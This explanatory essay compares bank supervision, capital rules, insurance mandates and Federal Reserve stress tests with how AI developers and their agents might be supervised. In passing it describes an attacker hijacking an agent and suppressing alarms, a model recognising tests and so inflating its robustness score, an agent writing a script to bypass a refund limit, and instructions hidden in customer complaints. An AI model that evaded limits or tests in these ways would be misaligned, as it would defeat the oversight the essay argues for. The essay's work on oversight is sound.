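The case for copying bank supervision depends partly on whether it works for banks. Researchers can't just compare closely supervised banks with others, because supervisors pay most attention to banks that are large or in trouble. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser instead compared banks of similar size in different Federal Reserve districts. The largest banks in each district receive extra attention, so a bank of a given size may receive it in one district but not in another. The banks that received more attention held less risky loans and had less volatile results, and they did not grow more slowly or earn less.

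In *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche (2021) study a natural experiment. In 1983 the regulator of savings institutions moved a district office from Little Rock to Dallas. Many of its supervisors left their jobs instead of moving, and examinations in the district fell sharply. Savings institutions there then took more risks than similar ones elsewhere, and more of them failed.

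Both results suggest that attention from supervisors lowers risk, and the savings study comes close to an experiment. Neither study could have been done on AI developers, because bad loans are common enough to count and compare, whereas the catastrophes Wills has in mind have not happened. Researchers could measure whether supervision reduces how often agents leak customers' records or break into outside systems, but they would have much less evidence about whether it makes a catastrophe less likely.

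SVB failed even though examiners had seen some of its problems. According to the Federal Reserve's 2023 review, examiners issued six findings in November 2021 about how SVB managed the risk of running short of cash. In May 2022 they issued three more, about its board, risk management and internal audit. They lowered one of its ratings that August and began work on an informal agreement that would have required the bank to improve. In November 2022 they told the bank to expect a finding on how it modelled the effect of rising interest rates. The agreement was still unfinished when SVB failed in March 2023, 16 months after the first of these findings.

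The review found that supervisors had acted too slowly on the problems they identified, partly because a policy change under earlier leaders had made staff feel they needed more evidence before acting.

Tarullo thinks policy doesn't fully explain the failures of supervision, since supervision of the banks that failed in 2023 fell short over several years under appointees of both parties. A bank's risks are hard to see, and senior officials find it almost as hard to tell whether their examiners are judging those risks well. Agencies respond by giving examiners procedures to follow, which can discourage the independent judgement they were hired for. Tarullo therefore expects serious failures to recur occasionally, even under leaders who believe in strong supervision.

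That diagnosis would fit an AI supervisor closely. The risks from AI are even harder to see than those in banking, and a new agency would be under pressure to prove that it treats companies consistently, which encourages checklists. Leaders can also cut an agency's staff. Tarullo cites a report from October 2025 that the Federal Reserve planned to reduce its supervision staff by 30%.

After the savings and loan crisis of the late 1980s, Congress tried to prevent late action by requiring regulators to take certain measures whenever a bank's capital fell below set levels. This didn't help at SVB, because its reported capital looked healthy to the end. For AI developers, a legislature could instead trigger automatic measures when findings go uncorrected. For example, a company that had not corrected a serious finding within 60 days could be barred from releasing its next model until it did so.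 Regulators already have similar leverage when a bank wants to merge, because they can withhold approval. Tarullo notes that banks may attend to supervisors' concerns much more diligently at such times. AI developers release models far more often than banks merge, so an AI supervisor could use this leverage several times a year. The drawback is that a company might argue harder over whether a finding is serious.

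Tarullo's best hope for better supervision is that examiners will use AI. Examiners at an AI developer would need to if they had to review hundreds of millions of transcripts, and ideally they would use another company's model.

### Capture, pay and who should employ the examiners

Regulatory capture means officials come to put the industry's interests ahead of the public's. One cause is money, as when an examiner hopes for a job at the firm, and another is daily contact with people the examiner admires. Close supervision makes both more likely because it relies on discretion, takes place in private and keeps the same people together for years.

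Bank supervisors have several ways to keep examiners from growing too close to the firms they supervise. They rotate examiners between firms, for instance every five years, and make them wait before taking a job at a firm they supervised. They also run horizontal examinations, in which one team asks the same question at many firms. Horizontal examinations would work well for AI developers. If an examiner asks five companies how many of their monitoring alerts a person reads, a company where people read almost none will stand out, even if it is on close terms with its own examiners.

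Waiting periods would be harder to impose. Most people who know how to train a frontier model work for one of a few companies, and a rule that kept them from returning for two years might stop them from joining the supervisor. Congress has exempted the bank agencies from the ordinary federal pay scale and could do the same for an AI agency, but developers could still pay far more. Wills suggests that the chance to serve the public interest and make important decisions will attract some talented people anyway. That may be enough if the agency needs only a few dozen experts in machine learning. A good bank examiner could learn to check who received an alert and what they did about it.

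A private body could avoid government pay limits. The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, member-funded organisation that oversees US securities brokers. It writes rules, examines firms, and can fine or expel them. A July 2026 plan would create a similar industry-funded body for AI developers, but it still appears to be only a proposal.

FINRA works under conditions that such a body might lack. A securities firm that deals with the public generally has to join, so it can't escape an unwelcome finding by resigning. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a public agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. FINRA also has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can offend any one of them without risking much of its income. A body that depended on five AI developers would lose about a fifth of its income if one withdrew.

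Whether firms can leave or choose their supervisor matters more than whether they fund it, since banks' fees also pay for the OCC. Under another version of the idea, government would license several private bodies, and developers could choose to join one in return for protection from some lawsuits over misuse by their users. US banks have a similar choice between a state and a federal charter. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and colleagues, 2014) studied state-chartered banks that state and federal examiners took turns examining on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners lowered the same banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. If developers could pick the body that examined them, they would have a reason to prefer a lenient one.

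A FINRA-style body could therefore be a reasonable way to hire scarce experts quickly, if the law made membership compulsory and a public agency could overrule it. Without those conditions, it would be a larger version of METR's arrangement with Anthropic. A public agency would take longer to build, but a company could not withdraw its consent, and the agency could act on evidence that must stay secret.

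According to EconoTimes, Anthropic has promised its own proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. A legislature that acted on it would need to change at least one of the current terms, the one that lets the company being examined decide which findings are too sensitive to publish.

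## Capital buffers: holding reserves against losses

Examiners miss some problems and find others too late, as they did at SVB. Bank rules therefore also require banks to fund themselves partly with capital, which is mainly the money shareholders paid the bank for their shares and the profits it has kept. The bank never has to repay this money, so its owners bear losses before depositors do.

### What capital is not

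Capital describes where a bank's money came from. The bank may keep that money as cash or use it for something else, such as loans, and bankers speak of "holding" capital either way. A new bank that raises $5 billion from shareholders and lends it all has $5 billion of capital and no cash reserves.

Liquidity is the ability to make payments as they fall due. Banks face separate rules for it because even a well-capitalised bank can run out of cash if depositors leave faster than it can sell its loans. Having plenty of cash also doesn't ensure that a bank owns more than it owes. The Basel Committee's *Finalising Basel III* (2017) describes a rule requiring banks to hold enough easily sold assets to last through 30 days of stress. The Committee is an international group of supervisors, and its standards take effect when each country adopts them into law.

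Insurance moves a loss to an insurer in return for a premium, whereas capital leaves the loss with the owners. Deposit insurance protects a bank's depositors but not its shareholders.

Capital is for losses beyond the average that a bank expects. A bank that expects 2% of its borrowers to default covers that cost with the interest it charges and the provisions it makes. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) explains that the Basel formula for banks that model their own loans aims to cover losses up to the 99.9% point, a level that losses should exceed in only one year in 1,000. Both authors work in the Federal Reserve System but do not write on its behalf.

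### The ratio, with an example

A capital ratio is a bank's capital divided by its risk-weighted assets. For example, a bank might fund $60 billion of assets with $55 billion of deposits and other debt and $5 billion of common equity, the strictest category of capital. This example uses simplified risk weights and leaves out trading and operational risk.

| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount |
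|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and government bonds | $5 billion | 0% | $0 |
| Mortgages | $10 billion | 50% | $5 billion |
| Business loans | $45 billion | 100% | $45 billion |
| Total | $60 billion | | $50 billion |

The ratio is $5 billion ÷ $50 billion, or 10%. Under the standards in the Basel Committee's *Group of Governors and Heads of Supervision announces higher global minimum capital* (2010), the minimum for common equity is 4.5%, plus a capital conservation buffer of 2.5%. This bank needs $2.25 billion to meet the minimum and $3.5 billion to meet the minimum and fill the buffer. At the largest US banks, the size of the buffer depends on stress-test results, under rules that the Federal Reserve (2026) revised in September. Banks usually stay well above the combined 7%. Large international banks averaged 13.9% in mid-2025, according to the BIS's *Highlights of the Basel III monitoring exercise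 as of 30 June 2025*.

A bank may draw on the buffer, but it then has to keep more of its profits. Suppose borrowers default and the bank writes off $2.4 billion of business loans. Its capital falls to $2.6 billion and its risk-weighted assets to $47.6 billion, so its ratio is about 5.5%. According to slides from the Basel Committee, a bank with a ratio between 5.125% and 5.75% must retain 80% of its earnings. That leaves less for dividends, bonuses and share buybacks, but the bank can otherwise operate as before.

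### Four jobs in one number

*Capital*, a chapter in an older FDIC manual for examiners, describes several things that capital does for a bank. It absorbs losses. After the write-off, the bank still has $57.6 billion of assets against $55 billion of debt, so its depositors are safe. Capital also makes owners bear risk. These owners have just lost nearly half their stake, and the prospect of such a loss gives them a reason to care how carefully the managers lend.

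Maintaining a capital ratio also slows growth. If the bank keeps $300 million of profit a year and wants its ratio to stay at 10%, it can add only $3 billion of business loans a year unless it sells new shares. Finally, US law makes certain interventions compulsory when the ratio falls to particular levels.

One ratio can do all four jobs because a bank's resources and losses are both measured in dollars, and its assets are a reasonably good guide to its risks. With AI agents, a rule that does one of these jobs may not help with the others.

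### Absorbing losses at a bank that uses agents

A bank already has capital against its agents' mistakes. Basel rules class a wrong refund as an operational loss, meaning one that results from failures of processes, people or systems, or from outside events. Banks could once use their own models to set this part of the requirement. The Basel Committee ended that in 2017, partly because such models had trouble predicting losses from misconduct fines or poor controls. It replaced them with a formula:

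operational-risk capital = business indicator component × internal loss multiplier

The business indicator component rises with the bank's income. The multiplier depends on the bank's own operational losses over the past ten years.

Suppose the component is $270 million and the bank has lost an average of $18 million a year, which makes the multiplier 1. The bank's AI agents then wrongly refund $2 million in one year. The ten-year average rises by $200,000, and the requirement rises by about $0.9 million, or 0.3%. In the EU and the UK, the requirement would not change, because regulators there have fixed the multiplier at 1.

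The bank can easily absorb a $2 million loss. The formula is weak because it leaves out how much authority the bank has given its agents. If the bank raises the refund limit from $500 to $50,000, the requirement stays the same until something goes wrong.

To set a requirement in advance, a supervisor would need a loss distribution, an estimate of how likely each size of yearly loss is. Small independent errors are easy to handle because thousands of them add up to a fairly predictable total, but rare faults that affect every case at once are harder. Suppose one such fault would cost $50 million. If it happens once in 50 years, the yearly chance is about 2%, and a bank that wants to survive 999 years out of 1,000 needs $50 million of capital for it. If it happens once in 2,000 years, the yearly chance is 0.05%, and the same bank needs no capital for it.

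Two years without a fault would hardly help the supervisor choose between these figures. The chance of two fault-free years is 96% if faults occur once in 50 years on average, and 99.9% if they occur once in 2,000 years. Loan defaults are common enough to count, and the records go back decades, but agents have short records that become less relevant with each new version of the model.

Nagaraj and Lee adapt a standard credit formula. A bank's expected loss on a loan is the probability of default times the share of the debt it would fail to recover times the amount owed. For an agent, they multiply the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its "blast radius", which is how much the action can reach. They warn against estimating the three separately, because an attacker who hijacks an agent makes harmful actions more likely, suppresses the alarms that would have limited the damage,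 and may gain wider access, all at the same time. In their simulation, the true expected loss was 2.1 times what the separate estimates implied, and the loss at the 99.9% level was 210 times the expected loss. Attacks occurred in 3% of the simulated sessions but in 98% of the worst 1%. They chose these inputs for illustration, so the exact figures matter less than the finding that separate estimates lead to too little capital.

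Where the harm is purely financial, a better option for the bank is to cap its losses rather than estimate their distribution. If its payment system limits agents to $20,000 an hour, they can lose at most $480,000 in a day, whatever the model does. That much capital is enough for a fault that staff will stop within a day. The cap applies only to money that leaves through that payment system, not to losses from a leaked file or a corrupted set of statements.

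### Harm that money cannot repair

Nagaraj and Lee argue that agents have no true equivalent of capital, because capital relies on three conditions that do not always hold for harm caused by agents. Losses must be measurable in a common unit, but there is no agreed way to equate a leaked medical record with a wrong payment. The buffer must be interchangeable. A dollar of capital offsets a dollar of loss from any source, but time set aside for human review cannot be used to restore deleted files. The loss must also be reversible, and a leak of customers' records is not.

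They conclude that, for irreversible harm, prevention must play the role that capital plays in banking. For example, an agent without access to the customer database cannot leak it. They prove that no budget for detection or recovery can substitute for prevention, but the proof assumes that reviewers cannot stop an irreversible action before it happens. A bank can relax that assumption by requiring a person to approve each release of records, but only to the extent that its reviewers catch mistakes.

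The argument is stronger about absorbing losses than about incentives. Courts routinely put a dollar value on irreversible injuries. The payment does not restore the victim, but a company that expects to pay has a reason to prevent the injury. Similarly, a buffer can make owners bear some of the risk even when it cannot undo the harm.

### Making a developer's owners pay

Owners of a limited company can lose only their investment. Suppose a developer is worth $20 billion, and each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its models cause $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $500 million a year, but the owners' expected loss is only $20 million. Spending $100 million a year on a precaution that removed the danger would be worth it for society but not for the owners. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, because a court can award more in damages than the company can pay.

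A bank-style capital ratio would not ensure that an AI developer could pay for harm to others, because a developer that raised most of its money by selling shares could meet the ratio without changing anything. Financial-responsibility rules address the problem more directly by requiring a firm to prove that it could pay, usually by buying insurance, as with compulsory car insurance.

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) uses nuclear power as the precedent for AI. Trout proposes that developers of the most capable models be required to insure against Critical AI Occurrences, events that caused or could easily have caused catastrophic losses. The developers' liability would be limited. It would also be strict, so victims would not have to prove negligence, and exclusive, so only the developer would be liable and insurers would not have to work out each customer's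 share.

In the US nuclear industry, each operator buys about $500 million of private insurance per site. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. This spreads a loss that is too large for one operator across all of them. But Japan's government has put the cost of the Fukushima accident at more than 20 trillion yen, several times the US total. A limit on liability makes it possible to sell insurance because the public bears the losses above the limit.

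Insurance can still improve a developer's incentives. If the developer in the example had to buy $100 billion of cover at a fair price, it would pay $100 million a year. The $100 million precaution would then be worth buying, because removing the danger would save the premium as well as the owners' $20 million. This works only if the insurer can tell whether the developer has taken the precaution. Otherwise the premium is the same with or without it, and insurance makes the owners less careful, as deposit insurance does with depositors.

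Trout expects insurers to model the risks, monitor the companies they cover, advise them on preventing losses and lobby for stricter regulation. He also expects compulsory insurance to reduce the winner's curse, in which the insurer that wins a customer with the lowest price is the one that most underestimated the risk.

A more recent article, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), supports a narrow mandate for the few developers at the frontier, covering only specific catastrophic risks. It would forbid captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure. A developer that pays premiums to its own subsidiary adds no outside money and gets no independent assessment of its risk, and the article expects the largest AI firms to do this if the law allows it. The main risk it identifies is that nobody will sell the cover, in which case a mandate would stop AI development altogether,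 a result it calls "a pyrrhic victory". It considers pools, in which several insurers share a risk that none would take alone.

Insurers, like bank supervisors, don't know how likely AI agents are to cause losses of a given size. They can charge extra for that uncertainty, but if nobody can tell whether the chance of a loss is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, premiums will mostly reflect how nervous the insurer is. Insurance is more promising for frequent, moderate harms, such as agents leaking records or damaging a customer's software, because insurers could build up claims data within a few years. A policy against a catastrophe that would also bankrupt the insurers is worth little to the victims, and its value lies in the inspections that come with it.

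Exclusive liability has a drawback when the deployer controls much of the risk. The bank decides whether its agent may refund $500 or $50,000. If only the developer could be sued, the bank would have less reason to set that limit carefully. Trout limits exclusive liability to critical occurrences, so the bank would still pay for ordinary refund mistakes.

### Slowing growth: Mehta's proposal

In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, published in July 2026, Pranav Mehta sets out "AI Safety Buffers" for models that developers use internally for research, testing and production. He starts there because companies use their most capable models internally first and few rules apply to that use. The buffers consist of testing time, audits and restrictions rather than money, so they would not compensate anyone for losses. Like bank capital requirements, they slow growth, because the developer must complete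 more safety work before expanding a riskier deployment.

Effective compute-at-risk, or ECAR, plays the part of risk-weighted assets:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. A is the model's autonomy and R is its reach, each scored from 0 to 1. A score of 1 means the model is as autonomous, or as widely deployed, as any system in the industry. Because the three are multiplied, a powerful model sealed in a test environment scores close to zero. Mehta would therefore set a minimum R for models above a certain capability, and rescore a model whenever its reach changes.

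Cumulative red-team hours count the time that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave. The measure multiplies each tester's hours by one weight for independence and another for access. The access weight is 1.0 for a tester who can examine the model's internals, 0.7 for one who can retrain it, 0.4 for one with a generous connection to it, and 0.2 for one with ordinary public access. Mehta calls these weights placeholders.

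The alignment robustness score runs from 0 to 1. It measures how consistently a model refuses what it should refuse, follows its policies and uses its tools with restraint, under hostile prompts and on long tasks.

The paper's appendix applies all three to an invented "Model X", a research agent inside a large developer. Training took 3 × 10^26 operations. The agent has many tools and a persistent memory but cannot release code by itself, so its autonomy is 0.70 (range 0.55 to 0.85). About 400 researchers use it. It also writes to a pipeline that feeds the company's production software, which raises its reach to 0.15 (range 0.10 to 0.25).

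The central estimate of ECAR is 3.15 × 10^25. Mehta instead uses the top of each range, so that a company that discloses little gets a worse score. That gives 3 × 10^26 × 0.85 × 0.25, or about 6.4 × 10^25, and puts Model X in the top risk tier, which starts at 5 × 10^25. A model in that tier needs 1,000 weighted hours of testing. Model X has had 1,680 hours, but most of them count for little:

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
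|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| A government institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

Model X's robustness score is 0.62, below the 0.75 that the tier requires. It behaves consistently on fixed hostile prompts but less consistently on long tasks in unfamiliar conditions.

A developer that fails both requirements faces four controls. It must restrict the model's network access to an approved list of destinations and suspend the model's access to the production pipeline until an independent audit is complete. It may not add users or tools, and it must pay for a block of independent evaluation before anyone reconsiders the tier. Mehta would also add a stricter tier for systemically important developers and tighten requirements when the whole industry speeds up.

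How much this slows a developer depends on which requirement its model falls short of. Model X needs another 412 weighted hours of testing. Fully independent testers with full access could do this in 412 hours, or about two weeks' work for five people. The developer's own team would need 1,373 hours. Either cost would be small for a company with billions to spend, so the delay would come mostly from a shortage of independent testers. A low robustness score is harder to fix with money, because more testing does not raise it and the developer may have to retrain the model.

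### Whether anyone can measure the inputs

Training compute is the easiest of the three ECAR factors to check, because a developer has records of the machines it used. But it is an incomplete guide to capability, as the case of o1-mini showed.

Autonomy has no natural unit, so an assessor can list Model X's tools and permissions but has to judge whether they amount to 0.70 or 0.55. For a general-purpose agent, the list is also unstable. An agent that writes code can build a tool the assessor never saw, and a researcher can connect the agent to a new system in an afternoon. Reach is also hard to measure. The 400 users are easy to count, but the pipeline matters more, and its effect depends on every program downstream.

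Small disagreements between assessors can change a model's tier. If a second assessor put the top of the ranges at 0.75 and 0.20, ECAR would be 4.5 × 10^25 and Model X would leave the top tier.

The relative scales also allow a system's score to fall when the system itself has not changed. If a rival released a system twice as autonomous as any before it and the assessors rescaled everyone's scores, Model X's upper autonomy figure would fall from 0.85 to about 0.43. Its ECAR would halve, putting it well below the boundary. Mehta considers it an advantage that the scale moves with the industry. That is reasonable for comparing companies at one moment, but a limit on danger needs a fixed scale, or at least a boundary that someone lowers each time the scale moves.

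The test-based measures have the same problems as validation. Hours of red-teaming measure effort, and 1,000 hours on chemistry questions reveal little about how an agent handles a payment system. Mehta wants to discount hours that repeat earlier tests. This would help, but nobody knows how much remains untested for an agent with open-ended uses. The robustness score applies only to the mix of tasks in the test suite. It could also be too high for a model that recognises tests, in which case the model with the least reliable score might face the fewest controls.

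A bank can set more precise conditions for expanding an AI agent's authority if it limits the agent to one job. For example, it could let an agent's total refund authority rise from $100,000 to $200,000 a day only after 3,000 clean trials under the new limit and a check in which reviewers catch 90% of planted errors. If the agent also takes on tax questions, the bank has to find new measures for that work.

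### Triggers: capital categories and capability thresholds

US law sorts insured banks into five categories by their capital. To stay in a category, a bank has to meet the requirements for all four main ratios, two of which are shown in the table. The table draws on the FDIC's *Prompt Corrective Action* (2022), a chapter in the agency's enforcement manual.

| Category | Total capital ratio | Common equity ratio | Main consequences |
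|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 6.5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4.5% or more | Limits on some kinds of deposit |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4.5% | No dividends; a recovery plan, usually within 45 days; limits on growth; approval needed for acquisitions, branches and new business |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Also limits on executives' pay; the FDIC may make the bank sell shares, shrink or replace its directors |
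| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | | Also approval for any unusual large transaction; normally closure |

According to the FDIC, these steps are meant to deal with failing banks at the least long-term cost to the deposit insurance fund. The last step comes when equity falls to 2%, not zero, because a bank that closes with some equity left is less likely to leave a loss for others. Many of the steps are compulsory, so a supervisor cannot keep putting them off in the hope that the bank will recover.

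Some AI developers have their own triggers, known as capability thresholds. A company describes an ability that would make a model more dangerous and says what it will do when a model acquires it. Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which can be met by either an observed or an expected speed-up. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met this threshold. It based this on its expectations about future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

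A trigger based on expectations is better than a capital ratio in one respect, because it can go off before the danger arrives, whereas SVB's capital ratio didn't reflect losses that had already happened. But an expectation is also easier to dispute or postpone. Experts with the same evidence could disagree about whether Anthropic had met its threshold in November or in August, while any two accountants with the same ledger should calculate nearly the same capital ratio. In its review of the August report, METR had already thought that the July models might have crossed the threshold.

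A bank whose capital ratio falls below 4.5% also wants to get back above it, and can do so by raising capital or shrinking. A developer that crosses a capability threshold has usually achieved what it was trying to do. Crossing the threshold is a commercial success as well as a danger, so the developer does not want to go back below it.

The largest difference is who controls the consequences. Congress set by statute what happens to an undercapitalised bank, and the bank can't change it, whereas a developer writes its own policy. Mehta notes that early versions of Anthropic's policy included commitments to pause, and that version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, replaced them with safety roadmaps and risk reports. A company may have good reasons to revise a policy it wrote before it understood the technology. But prompt corrective action is meant to bind people when they would rather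 wait, and a commitment can't do that if the company can rewrite it as the threshold approaches.

A legislature could let experts define the thresholds and set the consequences itself. For example, a developer that met any published threshold might have to notify a supervisor within a week and stop giving the model new internal permissions until the supervisor had seen the evidence for its safeguards. Companies might respond by publishing vaguer thresholds, so the supervisor would need the power to reject definitions that nobody could apply.

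The supervisor would also need discretion to act when the numbers look fine. The FDIC can lower a bank by one category if it finds, after notice and a chance for a hearing, that the bank is in an unsafe condition. Under a similar proposal from Mehta, recent measurements would set the basic level of control, but a model that crossed a declared danger threshold in a test would face tighter controls at once.

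A bank setting triggers for its agents mostly needs to choose a measure with little random variation. For example, the bank might halve an agent's refund limit if reviewers catch fewer than 80% of planted errors. With only 100 planted errors, the limit would often change by chance. Even with 400, a measured rate of 80% is consistent with a true rate of about 76% to 84%. The bank should set its triggers further apart than that range.

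### Gaming the risk weights

A firm has a reason to influence any number that limits its growth. Supervisors let many large banks estimate the risk of their own loans with internal models, which can be more accurate than standard weights. The Basel Committee acknowledges that this gives banks an incentive to make their risk weights as small as possible. Studies found that risk-weighted assets varied between banks far more than differences in their loans could explain.

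Suppose the example bank's internal model puts its risk-weighted assets at $30 billion instead of the standard $50 billion. Its capital ratio rises from 10% to 16.7%, although its loans and its $5 billion of capital haven't changed. The bank could then pay out $2 billion to shareholders and still report 10%.

The Committee responded with an output floor, under which a bank's modelled total may not fall below 72.5% of the total under the standard weights. Here the floor is $36.25 billion, so the bank must use that figure, and its ratio is 13.8%. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Financial Stability Review* (2018) states that the bank uses the higher of its modelled total and the floor. Mehta's paper reverses the rule by describing it as a cap on modelled assets at 72.5%. A cap would stop banks from reporting too much risk, but regulators worry that banks will report too little.

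Countries apply the floor differently. In March 2026, US agencies proposed new capital rules to replace a disputed 2023 version (R Street Institute, *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update*, 2026). The proposals would not apply the floor to trading risks that banks may still measure with their own models, according to *Basel III*, a summary by the consultancy Forvis Mazars. Michelle Bowman expects the Federal Reserve to adopt final rules for larger banks by the end of December (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026).

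Mehta expects developers to game his measures in the same way and borrows the remedy from bank supervision. Any trained assessor could use standard tables to score autonomy and reach, and that score would serve as the minimum. Developers would publish their own score beside the standard one, and outside auditors could check both. He adds that a developer cannot gain by skipping tests, because low testing hours automatically raise the requirements.

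If Model X's standard score were 6.4 × 10^25 and regulators copied banking's 72.5% floor, the developer could report as little as 4.6 × 10^25 and avoid the top tier. In banking, a lower score reduces the requirement gradually, but in Mehta's example the controls start at a boundary, so the floor should be the full standard score.

Regulators can check a 50% weight for mortgages against decades of losses. Nobody has a comparable record for agents with a reach of 0.25, so for now a standard table would rest on expert agreement. It would stop each company from choosing its own favorable number, but the numbers in the table could still be wrong.

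### Where Mehta says the analogy fails

Mehta names four limits to the comparison with Basel. Auditors can check a bank's balance sheet because it must add up, but no accounting identity ties an AI model's capabilities to anything else. Markets constantly reprice a bank's risk through its shares and debt, and he sees no such signal for a developer. AI capabilities advance over weeks or quarters, while credit cycles take years, so AI supervisors have less time to think. A central bank can lend to a bank when its buffers fail, but no institution can supply an equivalent if a misaligned model spreads.

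The missing price signal may be the least important of these. Even a perfect market in a developer's shares would price the losses its shareholders expect and leave out most of the harm to everyone else. The lack of a lender of last resort is more serious. A bank's capital only has to last until emergency lending arrives, so a buffer that is somewhat too small need not lead to disaster. A safeguard against an AI catastrophe would have to work without that backup.

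Mehta also anticipates a harsher objection, that his system might imitate the ratios and tiers of bank capital and reassure people without making them safer. His measures are estimates based on other estimates, AI may change too fast for supervisors to judge it well, and the US agency he suggests as host currently has little interest in enforcement.

He replies that he is transferring the function of the Basel rules, not their form, and that the three measures should be calibrated, and if necessary discarded, after trial exercises with developers. This is a good defence of a pilot, because asking every developer to calculate the same three figures would expose disagreements that are now invisible, and the demand for independent testing hours would be useful even if ECAR proved worthless. It is a weaker defence of automatic controls. Exercises could show whether two trained teams give Model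 X the same score for reach, or how long a developer takes to cut off its access to the pipeline, but not whether 5 × 10^25 is the right boundary, because that would take a record of harms to compare with the scores.

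## Stress tests: judging a firm by how it fares in a severe scenario

A stress test estimates how far a bank's current capital ratio would fall in a deep recession, so that the bank can hold enough capital before one arrives. Congress made these tests compulsory after the financial crisis of 2007–09. The Federal Reserve runs them on bank groups with at least $100 billion of assets and publishes each bank's results in June. The smaller of these groups generally take part only every other year.

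### From a recession to a capital requirement

The Federal Reserve writes the scenario itself. It first chooses a path for unemployment, then makes the other variables move much as they have in US recessions since the Second World War, according to its *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025). In the 2026 scenario, which applied to 32 banks, unemployment peaks at 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices fall by 39% (regreport.info, *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests*, 2026).

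A set of 21 models then uses the scenario and each bank's data to project the bank's losses and income over nine quarters. Some estimate losses on loans, others losses on securities and trading, and others project what the bank will earn and spend. Many rely on statistical relationships in past data, such as how defaults rose when unemployment did. The models also hold the size of the bank's balance sheet constant, so a bank can't improve its result by planning to stop lending. Banks with large trading businesses also face a sudden market shock.

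Suppose a bank has $500 billion of risk-weighted assets and $60 billion of common equity, a ratio of 12%. In the scenario, it loses $40 billion on loans and trading and earns $22 billion after expenses. Ignoring tax, its equity falls by $18 billion and its ratio by 3.6 percentage points, to 8.4%. The bank also plans to pay $2 billion in dividends over the next year, equal to another 0.4 percentage points of risk-weighted assets.

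stress capital buffer = fall in the ratio + a year of dividends = 3.6% + 0.4% = 4.0%

The bank must therefore have common equity of at least 8.5% to meet the 4.5% minimum and fill this buffer. The very largest banks face a surcharge on top. The buffer can't go below 2.5%, however well a bank does. A bad result raises the bank's capital requirement in proportion to how bad it was, even if its ratio stays above the minimum throughout.

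The Federal Reserve, not the bank, chooses the recession and the models used in the test. The largest banks also run their own tests, but they must use the Federal Reserve's scenarios. A bank that could choose its own recession would have an incentive to pick one it would survive, and an AI developer that designs its own safety tests has a similar incentive.

### Whether to publish the test in advance

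Until recently the Federal Reserve described its models only in part, and banks objected that this was unfair. A bank's requirement could jump without the bank being able to work out why. Industry groups sued in December 2024. According to Hintze (2026), writing for GARP, they complained that opaque models made the requirements volatile and sometimes unjust. The Federal Reserve came to accept much of this view. In 2025 it argued that publishing the models would let outside experts find mistakes and let banks work out in advance how a new line of business would change their requirements.

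Critics of publishing the models fear that banks will game the test, according to GRIP's *Fed votes to publish supervisory stress test models*. Suppose the models apply a 6% loss rate to two kinds of property loan, although one would really lose 10%. A bank that knows this can make more of the riskier, higher-paying loans without raising its capital requirement. Loan promises of just under a year use the same trick.

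Michael Barr, a member of the Federal Reserve's board, also objects that putting every change to the models out for comment "would cause the tests to stagnate" (Barr, 2026, *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*). The events of 2026 gave him some support. The final scenarios in February were "substantially similar" to those the Federal Reserve had proposed in October (Federal Reserve, 2026), and the board froze every bank's buffer until 2027 while it considered comments on the models. In the June test, the banks' combined capital fell by less than in any test since 2020, but the result changed no bank's requirement (Campbell, 2026, *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*).

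The board settled the dispute on 30 September 2026, by six votes to one. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the board will seek comment every year on scenarios and models and will average each bank's results over two years. *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (鲍), a Chinese news report, adds that Barr cast the dissenting vote, that the averaging starts in 2028, and that the Federal Reserve expects requirements to vary about half as much from year to year. It also quotes Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, who would rather use the test to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions than to set capital requirements.

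Secrecy doesn't help if the scenario leaves out the shock that matters. The Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) points out that the projected fall in capital shrank from 2.8 percentage points in 2024 to 1.6 in 2026, mainly because high interest rates raised the banks' projected income. The scenario has rates fall in the recession, so it never combines high unemployment with high rates. SVB's bonds, which lost value because rates rose, would have gained value in such a scenario.

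### What AI evaluations measure

Developers and outside groups also test AI models in difficult scenarios. These tests are usually called evaluations, and the results of different kinds are easy to confuse. A capability evaluation measures what a system can do when someone tries to get the most out of it. For the bank's refund agent, it might test whether the agent could write a script that gets around the $500 limit. A propensity evaluation measures what the system tends to do when nobody is pushing it, such as whether it writes that script merely because a customer is owed $600. In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, people try to make the system misbehave, for example by hiding instructions in a complaint.

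| | Federal Reserve stress test | Capability evaluation | Adversarial testing | Propensity evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the scenario? | The supervisor | Usually the developer, sometimes an outside group | The attackers, as they go | The developer or an outside group |
| What does it measure? | Fall in the capital ratio | Best performance on hard tasks | Share of attacks that succeed | Share of runs with bad behaviour |
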